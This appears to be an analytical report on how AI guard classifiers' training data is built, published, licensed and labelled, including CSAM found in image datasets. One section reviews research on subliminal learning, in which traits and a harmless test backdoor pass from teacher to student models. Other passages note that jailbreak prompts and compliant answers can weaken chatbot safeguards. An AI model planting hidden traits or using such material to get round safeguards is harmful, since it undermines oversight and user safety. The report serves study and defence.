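*HaloGuard 1.0* points out that a classifier trained on synthetic prompts can learn to recognise signs of machine-generated text, such as tidiness, instead of learning the safety policy. If a language model wrote all the harmful examples and people wrote all the harmless ones, the classifier could score well in testing by recognising the model's prose, but it would then miss harmful messages written by people.

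HaloGuard's paired prompts make this shortcut harder, because each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart in the same style. The team also applies the same disguises and formatting changes to both kinds of prompt, so the classifier can't infer the label from a role-play frame or a block of code. Pairing doesn't make either prompt resemble a real message, however, because the same model writes both. The team tries to make the prompts more realistic by having the generator imitate existing ones and by later rewriting some of the records to sound more human.

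Style can also distort test results. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful content and won by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. They had a different model paraphrase the 380 harmful synthetic prompts, and the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. If the score covers the benchmark's 1,100 harmful prompts, about 33 verdicts changed.

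This is reasonable evidence that a model can recognize text written by a related model, but it comes from one model in one early run, and the team did not test for the "fingerprint" independently. Even after paraphrasing, the synthetic prompts in the final version were slightly easier than the others for 20 of 24 systems, by a median of 2.8 percentage points.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

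In 2025, researchers reported that a model can pick up a trait from training data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment, which works as follows:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of eagles, through instructions or further training.
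2. The teacher writes unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait.
3. A student model trains on the filtered data. A control student trains on similar data from a model without the trait.
4. The researchers ask both students neutral questions, such as which animal they like best.

The student often ends up with the teacher's preference. In one case, a Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was uneven, though. Students chose some animals less often after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred those animals, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

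The original experiments found transfer only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. More recently, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found exceptions among small research models. When the teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, this happened in only 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base, but a shared base makes it much stronger.

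Researchers also disagree about the cause. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it generally disappeared when the model's instructions differed between training and use. Tang and colleagues did observe transfer with all the weights trained, so LoRA can't fully explain the effect.

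Filtering the data by content offers little protection. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a preference for dolphins passed to the student model through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The preference rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. The paper suggests recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly. More complex traits can pass too, as when Dubiński and colleagues partly transferred a harmless test version of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal is present.

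None of these experiments used a guard model, and there seems to be no published test on one. The effect may be weaker in guard models because the students in the experiments learned to reproduce the teacher's text, whereas a guard model normally learns to produce a verdict and takes the generated text only as input. The models that assign labels or write out reasons therefore look like a more likely route than the model that writes the harmful prompts. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It found that a biased judge could shift a student's behaviour through simple preference labels alone, although those labels rank answers rather than mark content as safe or unsafe.

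Developers also differ in how closely they meet the shared-base condition. Qwen3Guard comes fairly close, because larger Qwen models labelled and corrected the data for guard models built on smaller ones. Tang and colleagues found transfer between two sizes of the same research model in 18% of runs, with a median increase of 1.9 points. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard uses LoRA, but it is built on Google's Gemma and learned its written reasoning from Qwen models. However, guard models usually run with the same instructions they saw in training, and Nief and colleagues typically found the strongest transfer in that situation. The risk to current guard models is probably small, but a fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the question.

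### What people are spared

Prolonged exposure to hate speech can damage annotators' mental and physical health, and safety datasets contain much other disturbing material. Aegis 2.0's annotators averaged more than 7,200 annotations each. Having people write all the harmful examples as well would add to the burden.

For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA told its annotators to ignore samples with very graphic images. They could mark an image as unusable and tick a box for the reason. The rule is sensible, but annotators still have to see an image before they can skip it. The rule also removes the most graphic images from the human-labelled data, so the classifier may have few reliable examples of them.

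Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists measures that would go further. Employers could blur graphic images beforehand, tell workers what an assignment involves, let them move to less toxic projects and offer support to those affected. NVIDIA's main card mentions none of these, though the company may do more than it describes there. *AURA*, a Microsoft Research study of moderators, labellers and red-teamers, bases its recommendations for supporting them on a survey, interviews and workshops.

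Generated data reduces people's exposure to harmful text but doesn't end it, because someone still has to check the results. Two of the BELLS-O researchers approved every prompt, but only one reviewed the harmful replies, reading 200 of the 1,000. Sampling reduced the reviewer's exposure but left 800 replies that nobody had checked by hand.

Generating examples also helps with harms that are rare in existing data. Llama Guard 3, trained partly on synthetic examples of code-interpreter abuse, reached an F1 of 0.885 on Meta's internal test of that category, up from 0.683 for Llama Guard 2. The false positive rate fell from 67% to 12.5%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the synthetic data, since the two versions differ in other ways and Meta designed the test. NVIDIA also generated examples of harmless requests that receive unsafe replies, because its human-labelled data contained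 few of them.

The benefit for languages is less certain. All the human-written prompts for Nemotron 3.5 are in English, and NVIDIA used Google Translate for the other languages. Translation can cover a language quickly, but it won't supply the slang and insults that its speakers use. It also fails more often in languages where models have had little text to learn from. When the BELLS-O team had a model translate 720 prompts into such languages, 74 still failed the quality check after five attempts. Good coverage of these languages will probably require native speakers to write or check some of the harmful text.

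## What harm can follow when a harmful training set is published?

Publishing a safety corpus lets other researchers check and reuse it, but also gives its contents to anyone else who downloads it. The best-documented harm so far involves image collections whose publishers did not know everything that was in them. Text corpora carry different risks, some of which depend on what a reader could already get elsewhere.

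### The NudeNet images

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity. The images came from social media, image-hosting sites and pornography websites. From June 2019, anyone could download them from Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that nearly 680 of the images, about one in a thousand, were known or suspected child sexual abuse material, or other harmful images of minors.

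More than 120 of the images show identified or known victims, including survivors in Canada and the United States. *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (Taylor, 2025) reports more than 120 victims, but the Centre counted images, and one child may appear in several. There could be more than 680 abuse images, because the Centre searched only for material it already knew about.

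The Centre also found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It looked at 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier. The 13 teams presumably held copies of the abuse images, while the 29 could have run the classifier without downloading them. If those 50 works are typical, about 65 of the 250 used the images. The estimate is loose because the Centre doesn't explain how it chose the 50.

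### Six years without a report

404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, an app developer, unpacked the NudeNet dataset into his Google Drive to test a nudity detector he was building. Google's automated moderation flagged the files, and on 31 July 2025 he lost his email and the services his apps ran on. He explained where the images had come from, but Google rejected two appeals.

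Russo also reported the dataset to the Canadian Centre and to its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The Canadian Centre investigated and sent a removal notice, and Academic Torrents took the dataset down. Google restored Russo's account only after 404 Media asked about it, and admitted that it should have recognised during its review that the upload was not malicious.

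A spot check would probably not have found the abuse images, which made up one in a thousand. Someone who looked at 200 random images would have had more than an 80% chance of seeing none of them. Maiberg (2025), in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, points out that people who downloaded the set could not have known about the images unless they looked for them, although possessing them was technically a crime.

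Searching for abuse images is also legally risky. David Thiel, who led a similar investigation at Stanford, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that researchers may not search for such images and must report any they find. The usual solution is hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of each image with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, so that nobody has to view them. But access to these lists has been uneven. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes scarce documentation and opaque application processes. ROOST has an interest in saying this because it offers a free tool that makes matching easier, but Russo's experience suggests that independent developers need the help.

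Hany Farid, the Berkeley professor who developed the matching system PhotoDNA, told Maiberg that the victims had almost certainly not consented to the use of their images in training. He does not think a noble purpose justifies using them. This objection would apply even if no researcher had opened the files.

### What Stanford had already recommended

The NudeNet findings closely resemble those of Thiel's December 2023 study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. It examined LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion web links to images, with captions, compiled by the German nonprofit LAION. Developers had used parts of the list to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. Thiel combined hash matching with other methods, and the Canadian Centre checked many of the results. Outside reviewers validated 1,008 abuse images, according to 404 Media. About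 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so the data used to train earlier models probably contained more abuse images.

LAION had tried to filter its list with keywords and its own machine-learning tools. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the keywords made little sense, and that LAION could have excluded all known abuse images if it had worked with a child-safety organisation while collecting the links. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends that dataset builders check their images with PhotoDNA or a similar tool, or work with NCMEC or the Canadian Centre.

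NudeNet was four years old when this advice appeared, and it stayed online for more than a year and a half afterwards. A hash check during that time should have found at least some of the images of known victims. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection now makes much the same recommendation, and adds that distributors should give users a way to report illegal content and that university ethics boards should ask where a project's data came from. The advice to ethics boards seems especially useful, because a board could have asked any of the 13 teams this before they downloaded the images. A clean hash check would not prove that a set is free of abuse images, because it can only detect images that an organisation has already identified.

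### What removal can and cannot undo

By removing NudeNet, Academic Torrents stopped new downloads from its site, but it could not delete the copies researchers had already made or shared. Removing a dataset also doesn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that for image generators, most of the harm lies in the models, some of which people have used to make sexual images of real schoolchildren. He wanted hosts to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures.

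A nudity detector poses much less of this danger because it classifies images and can't generate them. Withdrawing every classifier trained on NudeNet would therefore protect fewer children than withdrawing those generators, although Farid's objection about consent applies to both.

Correcting a published list can also expose the harmful entries, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what was removed. If only the illegal links were removed, the comparison would identify them. LAION (2024) therefore removed about 65 million links, of which 2,236 were suspected of leading to abuse images. People who still have the old list can clean it by deleting every link that is absent from the new one. LAION found the suspected links without opening them, by comparing fingerprints it had computed in 2023 with more than 16 million supplied by child-protection groups.

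LAION overstates its case when it calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to material known to its partners. It notes that many of the links are probably dead, but it matched exact fingerprints, which no longer match if an image changes at all. It may therefore have missed resized copies of known images, as well as everything the partners had never seen. Thiel guessed that the total might be two to five times what he had found, but he called this a gut feeling, and the real number remains unknown.

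LAION also complains that it learned of Stanford's findings from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the list sooner, and security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first. But Thiel's project began because someone outside Stanford had raised concerns about the dataset and could not get anyone to act.

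### Four hazards in text

Most guard models judge text, and the risks of publishing text training sets are less well documented. A published text corpus could contain illegal material, expose personal information, give practical help to someone planning harm, or help people remove a chatbot's safeguards. A single record can do more than one of these, but each harm needs a different remedy.

Laws on written sexual material about children vary between countries, so a corpus that is legal where its developer works may be illegal for some people who download it. Hash lists are not much use for screening this text, because changing one word defeats an exact match and newly generated text has no earlier copy to match. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends hash lists for images and videos, and mentions a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn that also looks for signs of exploitation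 in text. A publisher using such a classifier would have to accept its errors or have people read the records.

Personal information is a concern mainly where a corpus includes real conversations. WildGuardMix, for example, has 1,888 prompts from chatbot logs. People tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers, and they can sometimes be recognised even after their names are deleted. Publishing safety labels can increase the harm, because a label such as "self-harm" makes it easy to find messages in which people describe suicidal thoughts.

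The nearest documented case again concerns images. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected* (2024) describes personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION's dataset. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links, and LAION removed every one that matched its list, although it confirmed private information in only some. People can request removal only if they know their data is there. If other developers had copied chat logs into new corpora, the people affected would also need to find every copy.

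A detailed harmful answer could help someone carry out a crime. The danger depends on whether the answer is correct, specific enough to follow, and hard to get elsewhere.

The last hazard is that someone could use the corpus as training data. Further training on harmful questions paired with compliant answers can undo much of a chatbot's safety training, according to published research.

### How much does a corpus add?

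Publishing child abuse images is no less harmful when other copies already exist. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that the children are revictimised each time someone sees the images. A publisher therefore can't defend releasing them by saying they were already online. Republishing personal information also adds to the harm, because each new copy makes the original harder to withdraw.

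How much a harmful training set adds to the practical help available to malicious readers, or to their ability to weaken a model's safeguards, depends heavily on what they can already get. Anyone can download the uncensored model that wrote BELLS-O's harmful replies, ask it the same questions, and also ask about their own circumstances, which a fixed set of answers can't address. Publishing such replies probably does little more than save a malicious reader some time. People who want a chatbot without safeguards can also download one already, so a corpus that would help them make another adds little.

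This argument is weaker when the answers come from a source the public can't use, such as NVIDIA's internal generator, or when specialists have corrected them. The BELLS-O team did not check whether its harmful replies were accurate, which makes the benchmark less realistic but probably also less dangerous. A developer who corrected the factual errors in such replies would make the training data better but also more dangerous.

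No one seems to have published a measurement of how much practical help a guard model's corpus gives. The argument that the risk is low therefore depends mainly on what similar material is already available, and it has to be made separately for each corpus and subject. It is fairly convincing for ordinary scams and insults. For a corpus with accurate answers about biological weapons, even a small addition to what is available could matter, and the developer would need much better evidence before publishing.

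### Prompts alone and prompts with answers

A harmful prompt normally shows what someone wants to know, and the answer supplies the method. Publishing only the prompts and their labels would therefore withhold most of the information that could help someone cause harm. It would also leave out the compliant answers, which can weaken a chatbot's safeguards if it is trained on them. This approach suits a classifier like HaloGuard, which classifies only prompts. Developers of guard models that classify replies have to decide whether to publish the unsafe replies too.

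Disguised prompts are an exception because attackers can use them directly. A request written to get past one chatbot's safeguards may also work on others. WildGuard's public corpus contains many such prompts, but they imitate tactics that real users had already tried, so they probably taught attackers little when the corpus came out in 2024.

Withholding the replies also makes the labels harder to check. Outsiders who received only WildGuard's prompts could not check its labels on harmful replies, which were the less reliable set. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing the refusals and harmless replies and showing the harmful ones to selected reviewers.

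### A classifier whose images stay private

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for new child abuse images that hash matching would miss. It published a detailed account of the classifier but kept the training images private. NCMEC helped to train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. Organisations can apply to use it for free through OpenAI's servers. According to ROOST, OpenAI approves only those that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

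The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier has sections on data handling, dataset composition, deduplication, training, evaluation and known limitations. ROOST describes it as the first model card for a classifier of this kind.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the classifier's performance on images that users had uploaded. The classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would then be about twice as likely to show abuse, so reviewers would see fewer innocent pictures.

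Early partners reported results that are harder to compare. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images, while at invideo AI one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Neither figure measures how many abuse images the classifier missed. A third partner, SafetyKit, reported a 90% detection rate, but only for drawings and animations.

In their article, Alexandra Rodriguez, J. Nathan Matias, Camille François, Margaret Mitchell and Juliet Shen welcomed the disclosure. They argue that platforms have relied on a handful of opaque classifiers, and that safety teams need published error rates to set thresholds and decide when a person should review an image. Three of them had other reasons to welcome the disclosure. François works at ROOST, which connected the classifier to its own review tool for the launch, and François, Matias and Mitchell had called for such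 model cards earlier in the year.

Their article nonetheless criticizes the classifier's results. They want OpenAI to investigate why the classifier caught a much smaller share of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and to show an improvement. They also object that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what an image classifier responds to. ROOST adds that performance was weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video.

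Few outsiders could legally repeat these tests. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that US law forbids companies from testing AI models with child abuse material, even if it is simulated, which makes safeguards harder to validate. The model card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has started research into the accuracy of detection tools.

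Mistakes are also harder to find in closed data. The Canadian Centre could examine NudeNet because it was public, and Thiel told Hendrix that his study was possible only because LAION had been open about its data. Developers have little legal choice but to keep abuse images closed, and a detailed model card is probably the most that outsiders can expect. Developers of text corpora have more freedom to publish, because researchers can lawfully read most of the text.

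## On what terms are the data and the weights released?

The developer of a guard model decides who may run it and, separately, how much of the training data outsiders may see. Users can't tell from the licence on the weights whether the developer had permission to use every training example.

| Classifier | Who may run it | What outsiders can learn about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | People who accept Meta's own licence | A short description of the sources |
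| Qwen3Guard | Anyone, under Apache 2.0 | A report on its size, languages and construction |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Anyone, under OpenMDW-1.1 and Google's Gemma terms | The names of several datasets, used alongside internal data |
| WildGuard | Anyone who accepts its terms | The whole corpus |
| OpenAI's child abuse image classifier | Approved organisations, through OpenAI's servers | A model card |

### Undisclosed, described and published data

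Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model, and then training the result on safety examples. It has not fully disclosed either Scout's training data or the safety examples. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores disclosure for the Llama 4 family, gives Meta a point on only five of the twenty data indicators. Meta disclosed, for example, that it trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's interactions with its chatbot. It got no points on the indicators for naming its public datasets, naming its sources of synthetic data, or describing the data well enough for someone else to assemble it. The scores cover only the base models, not the safety examples.

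A detailed description of the training data lets outsiders judge the method but not the individual records. Readers of the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* can work out that about 2.5% of the training data, or some 30,000 samples, is in Thai, but they can't check whether those samples are labeled correctly. The HaloGuard 1.0 paper explains in even more detail how its developers built the corpus, but its readers can't check the labels either.

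NVIDIA only partly discloses the training data for Nemotron 3.5. It names three Nemotron datasets among the sources, but also lists internal and synthetic data without giving the share of each. A bad record in one of the named datasets would be reason to suspect the classifier too, but a search that found none would not rule out a fault in the internal data.

### Permission to run the model

Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the weights for any purpose if they keep the licence and notices. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 under OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models, but the classifier is built on Google's Gemma, so users must also follow Google's terms and list of prohibited uses.

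Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) is free of charge but sets conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before Llama 4 came out needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse. Meta set the same threshold for Llama 3.2. Anyone who distributes the model must include the licence and display "Built with Llama". Meta can end the licence if a user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. A company that relied on Llama Guard as its only filter would then have to replace it quickly.

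Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. The exclusion probably applies to Llama Guard 4, since Meta built it from Llama 4 and it reads images. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based elsewhere can still sell products containing these models in the EU and have its EU staff work on them. Five of the seven non-English languages in which Meta tested Llama Guard 4 are official EU languages.

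Neither Meta's licence nor Apache 2.0 includes a warranty that a model does not infringe other people's rights. Anyone who uses a model under either licence takes on some risk from training data they may be unable to inspect.

### What a gate does

The owner of a gated model can approve access requests automatically or by hand, withdraw access later, and download a list of the people who have it, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Some classifiers less prominent than Llama Guard are gated too. For example, users of *AraGuard-E4B*, a classifier for Arabic and English, must agree to share their contact information.

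Meta requires people to fill in a form to request access to *Prompt Guard 86M*, a small classifier that detects attempts to manipulate a chatbot. Applicants enter their name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, and the site adds a location based on their IP address. They also tick a box to accept the licence, and Meta approves requests manually. This gives Meta evidence that a particular account accepted the terms, and a list of people it could warn about a faulty release.

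The form doesn't verify who applicants are or what they intend to do. Someone who wanted to study the classifier in order to evade it could make up an employer. Meta can't see what people feed into a model after they download it, so it would learn of most breaches only from complaints. Withdrawing access blocks further downloads from the official page but doesn't remove existing copies.

A gate also does little to limit who can get the weights, because Meta's licence allows redistribution. For example, someone other than Meta has uploaded a copy of Llama Guard 4 to Hugging Face that reproduces Meta's model card but shows no access form. Hugging Face counted 209 downloads of it in a month. The copy may comply with the licence if the uploader included the agreement and the required notices.

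Ungated copies probably appeal to users partly because they are convenient. A company that runs a gated model on its own servers has to supply an access token from an approved account, according to the documentation for Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalogue of models for Dell's customers. An ungated copy doesn't require a token, and it is also available to people whose applications Meta has rejected.

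Someone who downloads a copy can't be sure that the weights are the ones Meta released. The model card describes Meta's weights, and it would look the same if the uploader had altered them. There is no evidence that anyone altered this copy, but people who haven't passed Meta's gate have no official files to compare it with. To check it, they would need a signature or checksum published by Meta. Meta also can't warn them about a fault, because they aren't on its list. Copies of Qwen3Guard raise the same doubt, but anyone can download the official files and compare.

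### How terms accumulate

Every party that contributes to a guard model can attach conditions. Four documents govern the use of NVIDIA's hosted version of Llama Guard 4: NVIDIA's trial terms, an NVIDIA model licence, Meta's licence and the acceptable use policy that Meta's licence incorporates. NVIDIA's own guard model for nine languages has a similar set of terms because NVIDIA built it on Llama 3.1.

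Merging datasets combines their licence conditions. Suppose a developer merges three sets, of which the first requires credit to its creators, the second forbids commercial use, and the third requires adapted versions to keep the same licence. The developer can't sell the merged corpus without breaking the second set's terms, or release all of it under Apache 2.0 without breaking the third's. Removing the second set later would lift the restriction on sale but not the one on Apache 2.0, and would be possible only if the developer had recorded which rows came from that set. The law is unsettled on how far such conditions apply to a model trained on the data.

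A language model's licence can also set conditions on the use of text the model generates. Under Meta's current licence, a developer who distributes a model trained on Llama's output must begin that model's name with "Llama", even if it contains none of Meta's weights. This rule seems to cover a developer who uses Llama Guard 4 only to label training examples, since its verdicts are also output.

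Meta also restricted the use of output to train other models in its licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3, but began to allow it with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. A developer who finds a dataset marked "generated by Llama" therefore needs to know which version produced it. A cautious company would still want to know the source, although the conditions may not bind someone who only downloaded the text. The licence applies to people who accept it or use Meta's materials, and its definition of those materials doesn't mention output.

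A single release can involve many parties. Models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral wrote or judged parts of the data for Nemotron 3.5. NVIDIA lists licence terms for Google's Gemma but not for the Alibaba and Mistral models, perhaps only because those models' terms add no relevant conditions. NVIDIA names the models, so a customer can check their terms.

### HiveTraceGuard-Pro's licence record

In September 2026, HiveTraceLab released the weights of a small guard model for Russian and English under Apache 2.0, but kept the training corpus, its own test sets and the evaluation code private. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports what the team did and did not know about the 464,092 training rows.

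The team grouped its sources into six families and set an admission rule for each. The rule for public data allowed permissive licences such as MIT, Apache and CC-BY, and excluded sources with non-commercial, share-alike or undeclared terms. The team has not finished checking the exact licence of every source, and acknowledges that it based the Apache release on the family rules. A dataset with unsuitable terms could therefore have entered the corpus as part of a family that looked permissive. The team also acknowledges that the Apache licence covers only the weights and doesn't change the terms of the underlying datasets.

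The corpus has 19,551 distinct source tags, so finishing the audit at one minute per tag would take one person about eight working weeks. Many tags may lead to the same dataset, so it could take much less time. Starting with the largest sources would save time, but the team has a breakdown by source only for an earlier version of the corpus with 424,040 rows.

The authorship of the synthetic text is well documented for the part that the team made itself. Three language models, all named in the paper, wrote text for 5,300 rows. Another 47,421 rows are existing examples that software disguised, for instance by inserting symbols, and each row records its original source.

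Another 38,000 or so rows, about 8% of the corpus, are synthetic text from other people's datasets, and the paper does not identify the models that generated them. They outnumber the rows the team generated with known models by about seven to one. Meta's old restriction on training may be relevant if Llama 2 generated some of them, and the naming rule may be relevant if Llama 3.1 did. There is no evidence that either model was used, but the published record doesn't rule it out.

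The number of synthetic rows from outside could be higher than estimated. The estimate relies on tags, and the team's table of sources classes WildGuardMix as "real" data, although GPT-4 wrote much of it. "Real" may mean only that the team did not generate the data. A reader who took the word literally would miss that OpenAI's terms may apply to the text.

A licence dispute is probably a small practical risk for people who use the classifier, partly because dataset owners can't search a private corpus for their rows. The missing names matter more for security. If researchers found a hidden fault in one of the generating models, neither they nor the classifier's users could tell from the paper whether any of the 38,000 rows came from it. Other developers may well have similar unreported gaps, so Oblakov and colleagues' candour shouldn't count against them.

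### Should developers publish the data?

Publishing the data lets outsiders check the records and makes results easier to reproduce. HiveTraceLab supplies code that reproduces one of its published scores. Outsiders can run it because the test uses Aegis 2.0, which NVIDIA published. The team's best Russian scores come from test sets it assembled itself, and outsiders can't repeat those tests without the data.

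Published corpora also help others build classifiers. Roblox Guard, ExpGuard and HaloGuard all used Aegis 2.0, and this reuse is a strong practical argument for NVIDIA's decision to release it. HiveTraceLab trained on WildGuardMix and a Russian translation of it. Developers who keep their corpora private thus benefit from those who publish, and if nobody published, small teams would have much less to start from.

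A developer can have good reasons to withhold a corpus. Some of the content may be illegal or hazardous. Unresolved licences are a more direct problem for data than for weights, because publishing a corpus redistributes the text of every source. HiveTraceLab could reasonably wait until it finishes its audit, although outside readers might have helped it finish sooner. Good data is also expensive to make, and a company may not want to give it to competitors.

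Some developers may also worry that attackers would search a corpus for harms with few examples and concentrate on those. This is a fairly weak reason to withhold the data behind an open-weight model, because an attacker can already test the classifier offline as often as they like. Published descriptions of the data can also reveal which harms have few examples. Oblakov and colleagues report that only 31 of their training rows have the category label for Nazi propaganda.

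Developers who can't publish the text could still publish a list of its sources, with the licence, generating model and number of rows for each. Stanford CRFM asks for a similar list in its test of whether someone else could replicate the data, covering all the training data that is public or available from third parties and where to get it. Such a list contains no harmful text and gives competitors much less than the corpus would. Outsiders couldn't use it to check the labels, but they could check the licences and find out whether a classifier was trained on a source later found to be faulty.

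## How do shared datasets spread label errors and hide weak performance?

The WildGuard team did not audit the labels that OpenAI's moderation service gave to WildGuardMix's chat-log prompts, and other developers have since reused them. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that Fastino Labs trained on WildGuard's training set. HiveTraceLab trained a classifier on WildGuardMix and a machine translation of it into Russian. If the moderation service wrongly passed a harmful prompt, several classifiers may have learned the same mistake, one of them in two languages.

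Copying labels from an existing dataset also copies its errors, and later corrections to the original won't reach the copies. It also means developers often test a classifier on data closely related to its training data, which can make a weak classifier look strong. Copying is still usually sensible, since few teams could afford to relabel everything.

### How one label is copied and converted

HiveTraceLab took its labels from the source datasets without having people recheck them. It also made new rows from old ones. Oblakov and colleagues report 19,398 rows that place a harmful request inside a jailbreak template and keep the original request's label. The corpus's disguised copies of existing examples also keep the original labels. One wrong label can therefore produce several mislabeled rows, and correcting the original doesn't correct the others.

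The team acknowledges that its labels are only as reliable as those of its sources. For WildGuard, it cites agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.55 to 0.72), but this was measured on the test set, not on the replies that GPT-4 labelled for training.

Fastino Labs had GPT-4.1 add harm categories to the examples that WildGuard marked unsafe, then trained GLiGuard to predict both the safety label and the category. GLiGuard flags a prompt if either prediction indicates harm. A harmless prompt that WildGuard wrongly marked unsafe could therefore also get a harm category, and GLiGuard could learn to flag similar prompts through both predictions. Using the category prediction as well as the safety label raised the average F1 on five prompt tests from 87.0 to 87.7, but lowered F1 on OpenAI's moderation test from 73.0 to 69.0. Fastino Labs chose this rule by its average on the same tests it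 used for its main results, so the small gain may be partly luck.

Labels can change again when a developer converts them to a new set of categories. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) merged more than 55 public datasets into about 208,000 examples with two main labels, harmful and harmless. It included 2,598 training examples from Aegis 2.0, all labeled harmful. Aegis's "Needs Caution" label has no equivalent in a two-label scheme, so a developer must label such examples harmful or harmless, or leave them out.

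DeepSeek-R1 then wrote an explanation for each converted label. GPT-4o-mini checked whether the explanation agreed with the label, and people checked samples. The automatic check can catch a confused explanation, but it will pass a wrong label that comes with a fluent justification. In the last stage of training, a judging model rewarded the classifier only when its answer matched the converted label and explanation, so the label was treated as correct regardless of its source.

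The test data may also contain a conversion error. The paper's table of test sets lists all 1,725 items from WildGuard's test as "harmless", although many of the prompts in that test are harmful. This may be only a mistake in the table, but if the team scored models with those labels, it counted correct flags as errors.

Missing labels cause a different problem. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish classifier with five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Most of the older Polish datasets they drew on had labels only for hate. A post from such a dataset has no self-harm label because annotators weren't asked about self-harm. If a converter fills the gap with "no", the post is labelled as free of self-harm content even though nobody assessed it for that.

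### How many labels are wrong?

The best available figure on label errors comes from FutureAGI, a company that relabelled the data for its own guard model. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) gathered text from mostly public datasets, including ToxicChat and WildGuard's test set. A first manual check suggested that many labels depended on keywords and ignored context, so the team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every item again and checked samples of its proposed changes. Gemini disagreed with 20.9% of the 48,218 text labels, changing 9,738 from violation to acceptable and 341 the other way.

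Some of the disagreement may come from the team's earlier conversion of the original labels to its own four categories. Gemini may also be more lenient than the original annotators, so the disagreement doesn't mean that a fifth of the labels were wrong. But the lopsided result suggests that pooled public data contains many harmless items marked as violations, and a classifier trained on them would block too much. The team then reused each new label for a synthetic spoken version of the text, so any mistake Gemini made is now in the audio data as well.

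Wrong labels in a test set can also make a good classifier look bad. The HaloGuard team claims that most of its classifier's apparent misses are mislabelled benchmark items. That is plausible, but the developers have an interest in the conclusion, and its credibility depends on who judged the disputed items. A reviewer or model that applied HaloGuard's own policy would tend to agree with the classifier. A fair check would also cover the items that the classifier seemed to get right, because wrong labels can hide real errors too.

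### When the rules differ

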